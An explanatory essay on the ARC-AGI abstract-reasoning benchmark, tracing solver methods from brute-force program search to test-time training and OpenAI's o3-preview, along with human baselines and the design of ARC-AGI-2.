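Each puzzle, or task, consists of pairs of coloured grids. A grid has between 1 and 30 cells on each side, and each cell has one of ten colours. In the demonstration pairs (about three per task on average), some rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver is then given a test input and has to build the output, including its height and width. A single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, and the solver learns only whether the attempt was right. Chollet allowed three attempts, which ARC Prize later cut to two. Random guessing is very unlikely to succeed, since there are $10^{100}$ ways to colour even a 10-by-10 grid.

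In one of Chollet's examples, a red shape moves toward a blue one until they touch. In a simplified version, the first demonstration might show a black grid with a red L-shape near the top and a blue square near the bottom. In the output, the square has not moved and the L-shape sits directly on top of it. A solver might guess that red things fall. In the second demonstration, the red shape starts at the left edge, with the blue square to its right, and slides across until it touches the square. So the rule is that red moves toward blue in a straight line and stops on contact. In the test input, the red shape is below the blue square. Neither demonstration shows upward movement, but the solver can apply the same rule and draw the red shape just beneath the square. A program that had learned only "move down or right until something is in the way" would fit both demonstrations but fail the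 test.

To get this far, a solver has to see the red cells as one object and expect it to keep its shape as it moves. Chollet took such assumptions from the developmental psychology theory of Core Knowledge, which holds that humans have innate assumptions about objects, agents, number and space. The puzzles draw on all four. Objects hold together, persist when something partly covers them, and affect each other by contact. Agents pursue goals, so a line that winds around obstacles can look like something taking an efficient route (Chollet thought this assumption useful but perhaps not strictly necessary). Number covers counting, comparing and sorting, with quantities up to about ten. Space covers symmetry, rotation, inside and outside, and copying or enlarging shapes. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things, because people have to learn about those.

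Chollet's set had 1,000 tasks. He published 400 for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept 200 private. Later contests scored entrants on 100 private tasks. He made most of the original tasks by hand, because a solver could solve a computer-generated set by working out the single program that generated it. He also wanted tasks that would be hard to mass-produce, so that nobody could gain skill simply by training on more practice data.

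### The author's doubts, and how people do

Chollet called ARC a work in progress and listed its weaknesses. He had no way to measure how much generalization each task demands, which is the numerator of his intelligence formula. He hadn't shown that success on the puzzles predicts success at anything else. Because ARC had only 1,000 tasks, some of which overlap in concept, a program might solve many of them through shortcuts that require no intelligence, and he hoped public contests would expose any shortcuts quickly. He thought right-or-wrong scoring was too crude and would have preferred an interactive test in which the solver asks for new examples and gets a higher score if it needs less feedback. He also warned that psychologists have not settled what humans know innately, so the puzzles may assume the wrong innate knowledge.

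Chollet predicted that a program that solved ARC at human level would let people program a computer by giving it a few demonstrations, for roughly the range of tasks that human thought covers. He called this highly speculative and said it might turn out as wrong as Newell's hopes for chess, especially if the puzzles had shortcuts he had not foreseen.

Chollet's evidence that people can do the puzzles came from only three high-IQ test-takers, at least one of whom had solved each task. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people recruited online on the 800 public tasks. Most participants received five random tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit. On average they solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks. With two attempts, the rule ARC Prize uses for machines, the evaluation figure was 60.2%. On the first attempt it was 47.8%, which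 is hard to reconcile with ARC's reputation for being easy for humans.

Individual scores varied widely. A third of the people who got evaluation tasks solved every one they saw, and a sixth solved none. About a quarter left before finishing, so the true average could be anywhere from 56% to 69%, depending on what one assumes about the tasks they skipped.

For 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one person found the solution. Later papers often compare their programs' scores with a "best human" score of about 98%. Roughly ten people tried each evaluation task, and this score is the share of those tasks that at least one of them solved within two attempts. No individual achieved it. An exceptional person might do as well on the whole set, but nobody in the experiment attempted more than ten tasks.

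### Searching through hand-written operations

To build the solver Chollet suggested, a programmer first writes a small language of grid operations, such as "rotate", "keep the largest object" or "fill the enclosed area". For each task, the solver combines operations into candidate programs, runs every candidate on the demonstration inputs and keeps those that produce the right outputs. It then runs the best few on the test input.

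Entrants used roughly this kind of brute-force search in the first public contest, which the data-science platform Kaggle hosted in 2020. Johan Wind placed first among 913 teams with a program that solved about 20% of the private tasks. Brute-force search is limited by how quickly the number of candidate programs grows with their length. With 100 operations to choose from, there are a million possible three-step programs and ten billion five-step programs. The search also can't solve a puzzle that needs an operation the programmer never thought of, however long it runs.

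Most of the knowledge in such a solver comes from its author. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, list Wind's program at 39% on the public evaluation tasks, but mark the comparison as unfair because he had looked at those tasks while designing the program. On private tasks, which he had not seen, it did about half as well. This gap illustrates the difference between system-centric and developer-aware generalization, though the private tasks may also have been harder.

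At the end of 2024, ARC Prize acknowledged that the teams in the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the private tasks, all using some form of brute-force search. No single program came near that figure, but about half of the test could be solved by a method that few people would call intelligent. The private tasks stayed the same for four years after the contest.

### Language models on their own

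Plain language models did much worse than Wind's program. To test one, an evaluator usually writes each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, and asks the model for the output grid in the same form. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, scored 0%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks and 5% of the semi-private set. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21% and 14% on the same two sets. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models, so a model's provider may see them.

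In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, then a contest with more than a million dollars in prizes. ARC Prize later described the contest as an experiment to find out whether AGI needs new ideas. Chollet thought it did, and his main evidence was the low scores. He argued, as he had in 2019, that more training data would not help a model with puzzles unlike anything in that data. The puzzles require so little knowledge that a lack of it couldn't explain the failures. From GPT-3 to GPT-4o, developers had increased training computation many times over, while the score had risen only from zero to 5%.

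These scores were decent evidence for the scaling critique, at least in its weak form. But each came from a model that answered almost immediately, with no chance to test a guess against the demonstrations. A person who had to call out the output grid digit by digit, without sketching or checking anything, might not do well either. A model that reads a grid as a string of digits also has to work out which cells lie above one another, so some of its failures may have been failures to perceive the puzzle rather than to reason about it.

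### Thousands of programs per puzzle

Within a week of the launch, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported scoring about 50% on a set of public tasks using GPT-4o. According to LeGris and colleagues, he gave the model each puzzle as both images and text, with detailed instructions and examples of how to reason about such puzzles. The model then repeatedly wrote Python programs to turn the input grids into output grids and tried to correct its own code, for a total of around 8,000 completions. He chose which answers to submit by majority vote among the programs.

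On the full public evaluation set, Greenblatt's system solved 42% of the tasks with two attempts at each. ARC Prize reports 43% from its own test, which used 2,048 programs per task. People still had a large lead. The system failed 225 public tasks that at least one person solved, and it solved only two that no person did.

Sampling on this scale works because the demonstrations can serve as a check. If a fraction $p$ of the model's programs for some puzzle are right, the chance that at least one of $n$ programs is right is

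$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one in a thousand sampled programs solves a puzzle, a single try will almost certainly fail, but 2,048 tries will include a correct program 87% of the time. If only one in a hundred thousand is correct, that chance falls to 2%. The share of correct programs varies enormously between puzzles, so each tenfold increase in sampling brings another batch of them within reach. ARC Prize says more generally that accuracy will keep rising with the logarithm of computation as long as an external check can identify the correct answer.

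A wrong program can fit all the demonstrations, as the "move down or right" program above does. When Li and colleagues sampled programs from their model, about 9% of those that fit the demonstrations gave the wrong test output. About half of these were for puzzles where most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would have rejected them.

GPT-4o scored 9% on its own and 42% with Greenblatt's search, so on that comparison most of the score came from the search. But the search depended on GPT-4o to generate plausible programs, with help from Greenblatt's instructions, because a blind search through Python wouldn't find a useful one in 2,048 tries, or even two billion. In Wind's solver, the hand-written operations had narrowed the search. The system probably wasn't recalling published solutions, since it did just as well on the semi-private tasks as on the public ones. The result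 is consistent with the view that a language model alone is not enough, and in 2019 Chollet had already recommended writing programs to fit examples. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model contained nothing of use for an unfamiliar puzzle.

After reading Greenblatt's account, Jeremy Berman tried to go further with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* opens with the view that language models are bad at generalizing, but that the best of them might already have the understanding to solve ARC if prompted enough. In Berman's refinement loop, Claude wrote a batch of programs, the software ranked them by how well they did on the demonstration examples, and Claude revised the best ones, repeating the process over several generations. The loop scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for Claude alone.

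### Retraining the model for every puzzle

Greenblatt and Berman left the weights of their language models alone. In test-time training, the system updates a model's weights on the examples of the task it is solving, and discards the update afterwards. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, took the method apart to see which pieces mattered. Their system worked as follows:

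1. Before any testing, they fine-tuned Llama 3, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on artificial puzzles in the style of ARC.
2. Given a new puzzle with, say, three demonstrations, the system sets one aside as a practice test and keeps the other two as its examples. Doing this for each demonstration in turn yields three practice puzzles with known answers.
3. It flips and rotates the grids, swaps colours and reorders the demonstrations to make up to 250 practice puzzles.
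4. It trains a small set of extra weights, known as an adapter, on these practice puzzles, while the original weights stay fixed. Each puzzle gets its own adapter.
5. The adapted model answers the test in several flipped and rotated versions. The system turns the answers back to the original orientation and holds a vote in two rounds. The three commonest answers from each version go through to the second round, and the top two there become the two attempts.

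Test-time training raised the score on the public evaluation set from 18.3% to 47.1% without having the model write programs. In trials on 80 of the tasks with a smaller model, accuracy fell by 55% when the researchers left out the flips, rotations and colour swaps. It fell by 38% when they trained on each demonstration separately instead of building practice puzzles, and by 24% when all the tasks shared one adapter. Larger models scored higher before test-time training, but afterwards a model with 1 billion weights did as well as one with 3 billion.

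The practice puzzles add no information about the task beyond the demonstrations, except the developers' assumption that rotating the grids or swapping the colours preserves a puzzle's rule. In Chollet's terms that assumption is a prior, and evidently a valuable one. The rest of the gain comes from extra computation, which his formula doesn't count, so the system gets more skill out of the same few examples. Test-time training also fits his picture of an intelligent system better than a frozen language model does, because it produces a new skill program, the adapted network, for every task.

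The fine-tuning in the first step still matters, because Llama 3 does poorly on ARC without it. The artificial puzzles gave the model much relevant knowledge before it attempted a real one.

The MindsAI team had used much the same approach to win an ARC contest in 2023. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), the team's own account, attributes a 2.6-fold rise in accuracy to voting over transformed versions of a puzzle, and a further threefold rise to retraining on each puzzle. Both figures are for the private tasks, so they are better evidence than figures for the public set, which Akyürek and colleagues had used in part to tune their settings and which may have been in Llama's pretraining data.

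### Stating the rule or guessing the output

Greenblatt's system finds a program that explains the demonstrations and then runs it, which is called induction. A test-time-trained network predicts the output grid directly, without producing an explicit rule, which is called transduction. To test whether the choice matters when everything else is equal, Li and colleagues trained two copies of the same 8-billion-weight Llama model on the same artificial puzzles, one to write the program and the other to predict the output grid.

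The induction and transduction models mostly solved different tasks, although in theory they should converge given unlimited training data. The researchers ruled out chance by retraining the models from different random starting points. Induction models still solved much the same tasks as each other, and so did transduction models. Induction was better at counting and at rules with several steps, while transduction was better at judgements that are awkward to put into code, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical.

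Another advantage of induction is that its failures can be detected, because no program fits the demonstrations. The researchers therefore tried induction first and used transduction only when they found no such program. With up to 20,000 programs per task, induction alone solved 38% of the public evaluation set. Transduction with test-time training solved 43%, and the combination solved 56.75%. Akyürek and colleagues then used their own version of test-time training in the combined system and solved about 62%, slightly above the human average of 60.2% on the same tasks.

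The two scores are close, but people and programs solved different puzzles. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by how hard people had found them. Their models did better than people on the hardest group and worse on the easiest. Evidently, some puzzles that baffle people can be solved by short Python programs, and some that people find obvious are hard to code.

The training data are the part of this work most at odds with ARC's design, because Chollet had tried to choose tasks that nobody could mass-produce. By 2024 that safeguard no longer held. The researchers wrote solutions to 160 training tasks, each with an English description and a program for generating suitable input grids. One language model mixed and altered the descriptions to invent new puzzles, and another wrote the code for them. Together with some material from other sources, this produced 400,000 puzzles.

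Li and colleagues consider whether this is cheating, and answer that their real training data are the 160 hand-written solutions. Turning these into 400,000 puzzles is just computation, they argue, so the method uses examples efficiently, though not computing power. This is a reasonable way to count the human effort, but it leaves out what the language models contributed. When the researchers had GPT-4 write the puzzle descriptions instead of the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and changed nothing else, the combined score in an early experiment rose from 19.5% to 26.5%, because the puzzles passed some of GPT-4's knowledge to the solver. The researchers also concede that solving new puzzles doesn't make their system better at learning. It depends on the knowledge that people put into the original solutions.

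### ARC Prize 2024

The contest ran on Kaggle until November 2024 and drew 1,430 teams. Entrants had to solve 100 private tasks in under 12 hours on a single graphics processor, with no internet connection, so they could not use GPT-4o or Claude. MindsAI raised the best score on these tasks from 33% before the contest to 55.5%, but was not eligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its code. The ARChitects, who also used test-time training, won first prize with 53.5%, helped in part by Li and colleagues' puzzles. The next two teams scored 40% each. Nobody reached the 85% required for the grand prize.

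A score near 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the two-point gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects is too small to show which team's program was better. Teams had also made about 10,000 submissions against the same private tasks since 2019, by ARC Prize's estimate. Each submission returned a score, so developers could gradually fit their programs to tasks they never saw.

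Limits on computing power also lowered some methods' scores. Li and colleagues had to cut their system down to a few hundred programs per task, without test-time training, and it scored 19% on the private tasks. But this reduced version solved 36.5% of the public evaluation set, so the computing limits can't explain the whole drop from 56.75% to 19%. Either the private tasks are harder or the 2024 public scores overstated the systems' abilities. Akyürek and colleagues' combined system also scored lower on unpublished tasks, with 47.5% on the semi-private set compared with about 62% on the public one.

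Comparing each model with and without its additions gives some idea of where the progress came from:

| Model and method | Without the method | With it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sampling programs (Greenblatt) | 5% | 43% | semi-private |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refinement loop (Berman) | 14% | 53.6% | semi-private |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3, test-time training and voting (Akyürek and colleagues) | 18.3% | 47.1% | public evaluation |
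| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1, test-time training and reranking (Li and colleagues) | 29.1% | 43% | public evaluation |

In every row, test-time adaptation (any method by which a system changes or searches in response to the task in front of it) accounts for a large part of the final score. No model released by the end of the contest, whatever its size, solved ARC by answering in one go. The contributions of the language model and the method multiply more than they add, so the score can't be divided by crediting the first column to the model and the difference to the method. If a model never proposes a right program, no amount of sampling will find one, and in the formula above, raising $p$ tenfold helps about as much as making ten times as many attempts. Better models could therefore raise the score a great deal when combined with search, even if they gained only a few points on their own.

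By then it was already getting harder to distinguish a model from what had been added to it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, and published a chart showing that its accuracy on problems from a mathematics contest rose steadily as test-time computation increased exponentially. ARC Prize thought this extremely similar to Greenblatt's results. The preview solved 21% of ARC's public evaluation tasks, no more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did without long reasoning. But OpenAI had trained o1 to do for itself something like the search that Greenblatt had needed to build by hand for one kind of puzzle.

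## OpenAI's o3 result of December 2024

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model after o1, and ARC Prize presented the model's scores during the broadcast. o3 solved 75.7% of the semi-private tasks on a modest computing budget, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same set. OpenAI never released the tested model. The o3 it released in April 2025 was different, so ARC Prize now calls the first one o3-preview.

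### The test

Chollet reports in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI chose two settings for the test. The model produced 6 samples, or separate attempts, for each task in the low-compute setting and 1,024 in the high-compute setting. The post's table labels the settings the other way round, because "high" there means high efficiency.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Cost per task |
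|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

On the semi-private set, the extra samples raised the score by about 12 points and the time per task from 1.3 minutes to 13.8. Scores on the public set were somewhat higher. Those tasks had been on the web for years, so the pretraining data may have included some of them. At low compute, the gap could also be due to chance, since a score near 76% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about four points.

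Both public scores are well above the 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues' participants averaged on the same tasks. But even the high-compute run failed 34 public tasks, and Chollet gave o3's failures on very easy tasks as a reason to think it wasn't AGI. He also wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was close to saturation even without o3, because a large ensemble of low-compute programs from the Kaggle contest could now score 81% on the private tasks.

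The dollar figures are less certain than the token counts. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize multiplied the tokens by a stand-in price, which it changed twice. The first estimates were about $20 per task at low compute and $3,400 at high compute. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded $6,677 for the low-compute run on all 400 public tasks. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, and every figure rose about tenfold. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported the new high-compute estimate as close to $30,000 per task. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens.

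The table above uses that last price throughout. ARC Prize's own table still uses the March price for the low-compute public run, which comes to $167 per task. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

### The models before and after

A month later, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compared o3-preview's scores on the semi-private set with those of o1 and two new reasoning models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

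| Model | Score | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 |
| o1, low | 20.5% | 7,000 |
| o1, medium | 31% | 13,000 |
| o1, high | 35% | 22,000 |
| o3-preview, low | 75.7% | 335,000 |
| o3-preview, high | 87.5% | 57 million |

Even at low compute, o3-preview used about 15 times as many tokens as o1 did at its highest setting. Between its low and high settings, o1 gained 14.5 points by using roughly three times as many tokens. At that rate per doubling, it would reach about 70% at 335,000 tokens, not far below o3-preview. But its gains were already slowing, and at the rate between medium and high it would reach only about 56%. Nobody has shown that o1 could make good use of so many tokens. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of o3-preview's lead came from a better model and how much from using more tokens.

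ARC Prize tested the released o3 in April 2025, along with a smaller model, o4-mini. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, where it returned no answer for seven tasks. At the same settings, o4-mini scored 21% and 42%.

At the high setting, o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this score off its leaderboard because the quickest answers were the most accurate and the missing tasks tended to be ones the models also failed at lower settings. If the missing tasks count as failures, the score is about 30%.

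OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 could not use as much test-time computation as the preview. It also said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC, had added the ability to read images, and had tuned the model for chat and other products. Because of these multiple changes, the drop from 76% to 53% can't be attributed to any one of them. The released model still scored 1.5 times o1's best result without direct training on the puzzles, though ARC Prize thinks its training data probably included some of them from the web.

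### How o3-preview may have worked

OpenAI published little about how the model works, so Chollet offered an explanation in his post that he said was speculation. He described a language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. Given a prompt, an ordinary model retrieves the best-fitting program and applies it, which fails when a puzzle needs a combination that isn't in the store. Chollet conjectured that o3 makes new combinations at test time by searching over chains of thought, which are written reasoning steps that lead to an answer. A second model would presumably rate how promising each chain looked, and the search would backtrack from the bad ones. He compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games that searches a tree of possible moves and uses a neural network to guide the search.

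Chollet saw two weaknesses in such a system. A chain of thought is in effect a program written in English, but unlike the Python programs in Greenblatt's system, it can't be run on the demonstrations to see whether it works. The search therefore has to rely on the judging model, which might be wrong about unfamiliar puzzles. He also thought that o3 depended on chains of thought labelled by human experts, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

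R1-Zero gives some reason to doubt the second point. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without human examples of reasoning, and it scored almost the same as R1, which was trained with such examples. ARC Prize concluded that human labelling isn't necessary in fields where a computer can check the answers. But R1-Zero solved only 14% of the tasks, so we can't infer from its result what a score of 76% requires.

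OpenAI's staff described something simpler than Chollet's search. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese called the o-series models still "just" language models and said that o3 beat o1 because it had received more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* later reported that training computation and reasoning at test time had each increased by an order of magnitude. Neither statement mentions a tree of alternatives or a separate judge. Through reinforcement learning, a model could also learn to try an idea, notice that it fails and go back, within one long chain of thought. An outside observer would find this hard to distinguish from the kind of search Chollet had in mind.

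The token counts are a little evidence that the high-compute setting ran the same procedure more often and didn't search any deeper. On the semi-private tasks, each sample took about 56,000 tokens, whether there were 6 samples or 1,024. The public set fits less well, with about 46,000 tokens per sample at low compute and 23,000 at high compute. The counts also don't show what happened within a sample.

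ARC Prize's post also leaves out how the system picked its final answers from the samples. In the comments on *o3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter first assumed that the model used tree search, then passed on a rumour that it wrote separate chains of thought and submitted the most common answer. Nobody in the discussion could confirm the rumour.

Voting would need the right grid to be among the most common answers, whereas Greenblatt's method could succeed with one correct program among thousands. Suppose that a single chain of thought produces the right grid 20% of the time and its most common wrong grid 10% of the time. Six samples will contain no right answer about a quarter of the time. Among 1,024 samples, the right grid will appear about 205 times and the wrong one about 102 times, so the vote will almost always pick the right one. But if two wrong grids are each more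 common than the right one, extra samples make failure more likely, because the solver gets only two attempts. So if the rumour is true, the high-compute run mostly helped with puzzles where the right answer was already among the model's most common answers.

### Training on ARC tasks

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had no untrained version to test, so nobody could say how much the training contributed to the score. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* objects that the score means something different from the scores of models that had not practised on such puzzles. It adds that people had to arrange this practice because o3 didn't decide to do it itself, and that if general intelligence takes countless such skills, someone would have to arrange training for each.

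Chollet's reply was that the training set exists for this purpose. OpenAI staff said that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the model was a general one. Entrants in the 2024 contest had trained on ARC tasks too, as Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, points out in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*

Practice on ARC puzzles can't account for most of the score by itself. Akyürek and colleagues' Llama model had also trained on ARC-style puzzles, and it solved only 18.3% of the public evaluation tasks before test-time training. But it was probably far smaller than o3-preview, and a stronger model may learn more from the same practice. Practice is a stronger objection to the comparison with GPT-4o and o1, because some of the gap may reflect familiarity with the format and the usual kinds of rule. In Chollet's terms,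 the 300 tasks added to o3-preview's priors, and its developers knew what type of puzzle was coming.

A commenter under *o3* raised the more serious suspicion that OpenAI could have seen the semi-private tasks themselves, because ARC Prize had already run OpenAI's earlier models on them. The commenter had no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the tasks.

### Trying many known operations

In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) argue that o3's score comes from knowledge and computing power, not from intelligence. They work at Lab42, a Swiss institute that hosted the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023. They reason that every ARC rule combines operations from a small set, and that the demonstrations show whether a proposed rule works. A system can therefore try huge numbers of combinations until one fits, much as Wind's program did.

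They add that an ARC solver doesn't have to work out how to represent the problem, which is often the hardest part. Someone planning a long journey has to decide what matters (money, time, comfort) before comparing routes. In ARC, the problem is always represented as finding the simplest combination of operations that turns the inputs into the outputs. Most problems outside mathematics also don't allow unlimited trials. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try out several ways of taking a bend. A robot can practise in a simulation only if its makers already know enough about the situation to simulate it.

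This account of o3 is open to doubt. Pfister and Jud take the claim that o3 explores an enormous number of paths from Chollet's post, and Chollet was guessing. If o3-preview only wrote independent chains of thought, it tried far fewer candidates than they suppose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimated that beating ARC by brute force would take more than 100 million candidate programs per task. At low compute, o3-preview wrote about 335,000 tokens per task, enough for only a few thousand candidates even at 100 tokens each. A commenter under *o3* similarly argued that six samples were enough to beat o1 easily, so the thousands of dollars per task spent in the high-compute setting can't be the main explanation for o3's performance.

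Pfister and Jud could answer that a few thousand well-chosen guesses are still guesses, and that the ability to choose them well is knowledge from training. Wind gave his program a list of grid operations. Nobody gave o3 such a list, but it could have learned equivalents from its training data. The remaining disagreement is about how to weigh knowledge against search. Chollet's formula discounts priors but not computation, so it supports their objection to o3's reliance on knowledge but not their objection to its reliance on search. They also want efficiency to count, and by that standard using 172 times the computation for 12 more points looks poor.

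Their criticism of the benchmark doesn't depend on how o3 works. People can also check their guesses against the demonstrations, so the format isn't unfair to them, but a high score is little evidence of ability on problems without such a check. Another commenter under *o3* compared ARC to board games. Deep Blue's brute force was enough for chess but failed at Go, where the possibilities multiply much faster, and ARC's small grids seem closer to chess. The commenter conceded that this might be little comfort, since Deep Blue did win.

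As a replacement, Pfister and Jud propose testing systems in a range of simulated worlds, such as Mars or a universe with four spatial dimensions, and never testing in the same world twice. They hadn't built such a test, and anyone who did would still have to decide how to compare success across such different worlds.

### Failure on large grids

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, noticed that a simpler property of the public tasks, the total number of cells in their demonstration grids, predicted the models' failures. Language models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but did poorly above about 512 cells, while o3 could handle up to perhaps 4,096. Most ARC tasks have around 1,024 cells, so a model whose limit rises past that size will gain many points at once, even if its reasoning has improved only a little.

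Bober-Irizar used the human results from *H-ARC* to check whether larger puzzles have harder rules, and found that size made no clear difference to how often people succeeded. Compared with the average participant, o3 did better on small tasks and worse on the largest.

He thinks the model struggles because it reads the grid as a string of digits, so vertically adjacent cells may be 60 tokens apart. To recognise an object, it must match digits across several such gaps, then write an answer of up to 1,800 tokens while keeping track of position. In several cases o3's answer clearly reflected the right idea but skipped a row or was the wrong size. In earlier work with LLaMA and GPT-4, he and his collaborators had the models try each puzzle both row by row and column by column, which raised scores by up to a factor of two.

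He also ran a small experiment with o1-mini, a cheaper relative of o1. He took 39 public tasks that it had solved at the first try and doubled every row and column, so that each cell became a two-by-two block. The enlarged puzzles look much the same to a person, but the model solved only 8 of them. Some of that drop is ordinary inconsistency, because o1-mini had solved 57 tasks in ARC Prize's test and only these 39 again. But at that repeat rate, it would have solved about 27 of the enlarged versions.

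The experiment shows that a model that has found the rule at the original scale can fail solely because the grid is larger. It doesn't show this for o3, which Bober-Irizar had no access to, and "perception" isn't quite the right word for a difficulty that includes copying out a long answer without error. He concludes that ARC may have understated how well earlier models could reason and overstated how much better o3 was. He doesn't blame only the benchmark, though, because a general intelligence should be able to handle a large grid, even one presented as a string of digits.

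## ARC-AGI-2 and the rise in scores, 2025 to 2026

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after OpenAI announced o3-preview's scores. The puzzles still use coloured grids with a few demonstrations, and a solver still gets two attempts at each test input, but the rules for transforming the grids are more complicated. The released o3, which had solved 53% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, solved 3% of the new ones. By September 2026 the best models were solving 95%.

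### More rules per puzzle

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) designed ARC-AGI-2 to fix several faults in the first version. Brute-force search had solved about half of the private tasks, and entrants had been tuning their programs against the same 100 tasks for four years. The public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the private ones, so scores on one set did not reliably predict scores on the other. Able people could solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort, which left little room to measure differences in their ability. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that most of the old tasks took only one or two steps of reasoning.

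According to ARC Prize (2025), the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets leave out every task that entrants solved in the 2020 contest. The designers also wrote tasks that need longer programs, so blind search takes far more computation. If each step can be any of 100 grid operations, there are ten billion times as many ten-step programs as five-step programs.

Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks had a single rule, such as "objects fall down". The designers made the new ones harder in four ways:

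- Some tasks apply several rules at once. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, change the size of the coloured objects and fit each object into the hole of the same shape.
- Some have steps that depend on earlier steps. The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the last one went, so there is no way to skip to the end.
- Some have a rule that varies with the context. The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, for example, and the colour of their outlines determines which side.
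- Some define their own symbols. One grid contains a key made of coloured rectangles with holes in them. If the key has a green rectangle with three holes, then any shape elsewhere with three holes has to become green.

ARC Prize found that when reasoning models failed the symbol tasks, they tried mirroring the grid and checking it for symmetry but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything. The same models reliably solved tasks with only one or two rules that applied to the whole grid.

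Older programs scored much lower on the new tasks. Wind's brute-force solver from 2020 fell from 17% on ARC-AGI-1 to 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and the ARChitects' winning program from 2024 fell from 56% to 2.5%. Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise, so o3's 3% was not meaningfully better than either program's score.

Some of this drop follows from how the designers chose the tasks. They removed tasks that earlier programs could solve and aimed new ones at the known weaknesses of reasoning models, so existing systems were bound to do badly at first. The new grids are also generally larger and contain more objects. Bober-Irizar had already found that enlarging a grid could make a model fail even when it had the right rule, and ARC-AGI-2 requires solvers to read and copy more cells as well as combine more rules. Because the designers changed the grids and the rules together, we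 can't attribute the low scores of 2025 to the rules alone, and some of the later rise may have come from models getting better at handling large grids.

### The human study

ARC Prize had no official figures of its own for human performance on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, it tested 407 people in person between November 2024 and May 2025. Each worked alone at a computer in a 90-minute session and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, many of which were not included in the benchmark, and 62% of the attempts were correct.

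In the 2025 study, the median attempt at an ARC-AGI-2 task took 2.3 minutes, and the average time to complete a task was 2.7 minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next version of the benchmark, reports averages of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task. The 5-minute average is almost twice the 2025 one, but by either figure people need several times as long for ARC-AGI-2 tasks as for ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

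ARC Prize often says that each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two people within two attempts. A task was included in the evaluation sets only if it met this condition, so people can solve every task in those sets, but not necessarily the same person. An individual who tried a whole set would probably fall well short of solving it all.

How well the average person does is less certain. ARC Prize listed 60% at the launch. Chollet and colleagues give 66% for all attempted test inputs and 75% when they average by task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the 75% figure apparently comes mostly from the large public training set, where the designers put the tasks that most people found easy. If so, 60% is the better figure to compare models against, because ARC Prize scores them on the harder evaluation tasks. Even 60% may slightly understate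 human ability. The researchers counted any look at a task that lasted over five seconds as an attempt, and participants, who earned $5 per solution, had a reason to give up quickly on hard tasks.

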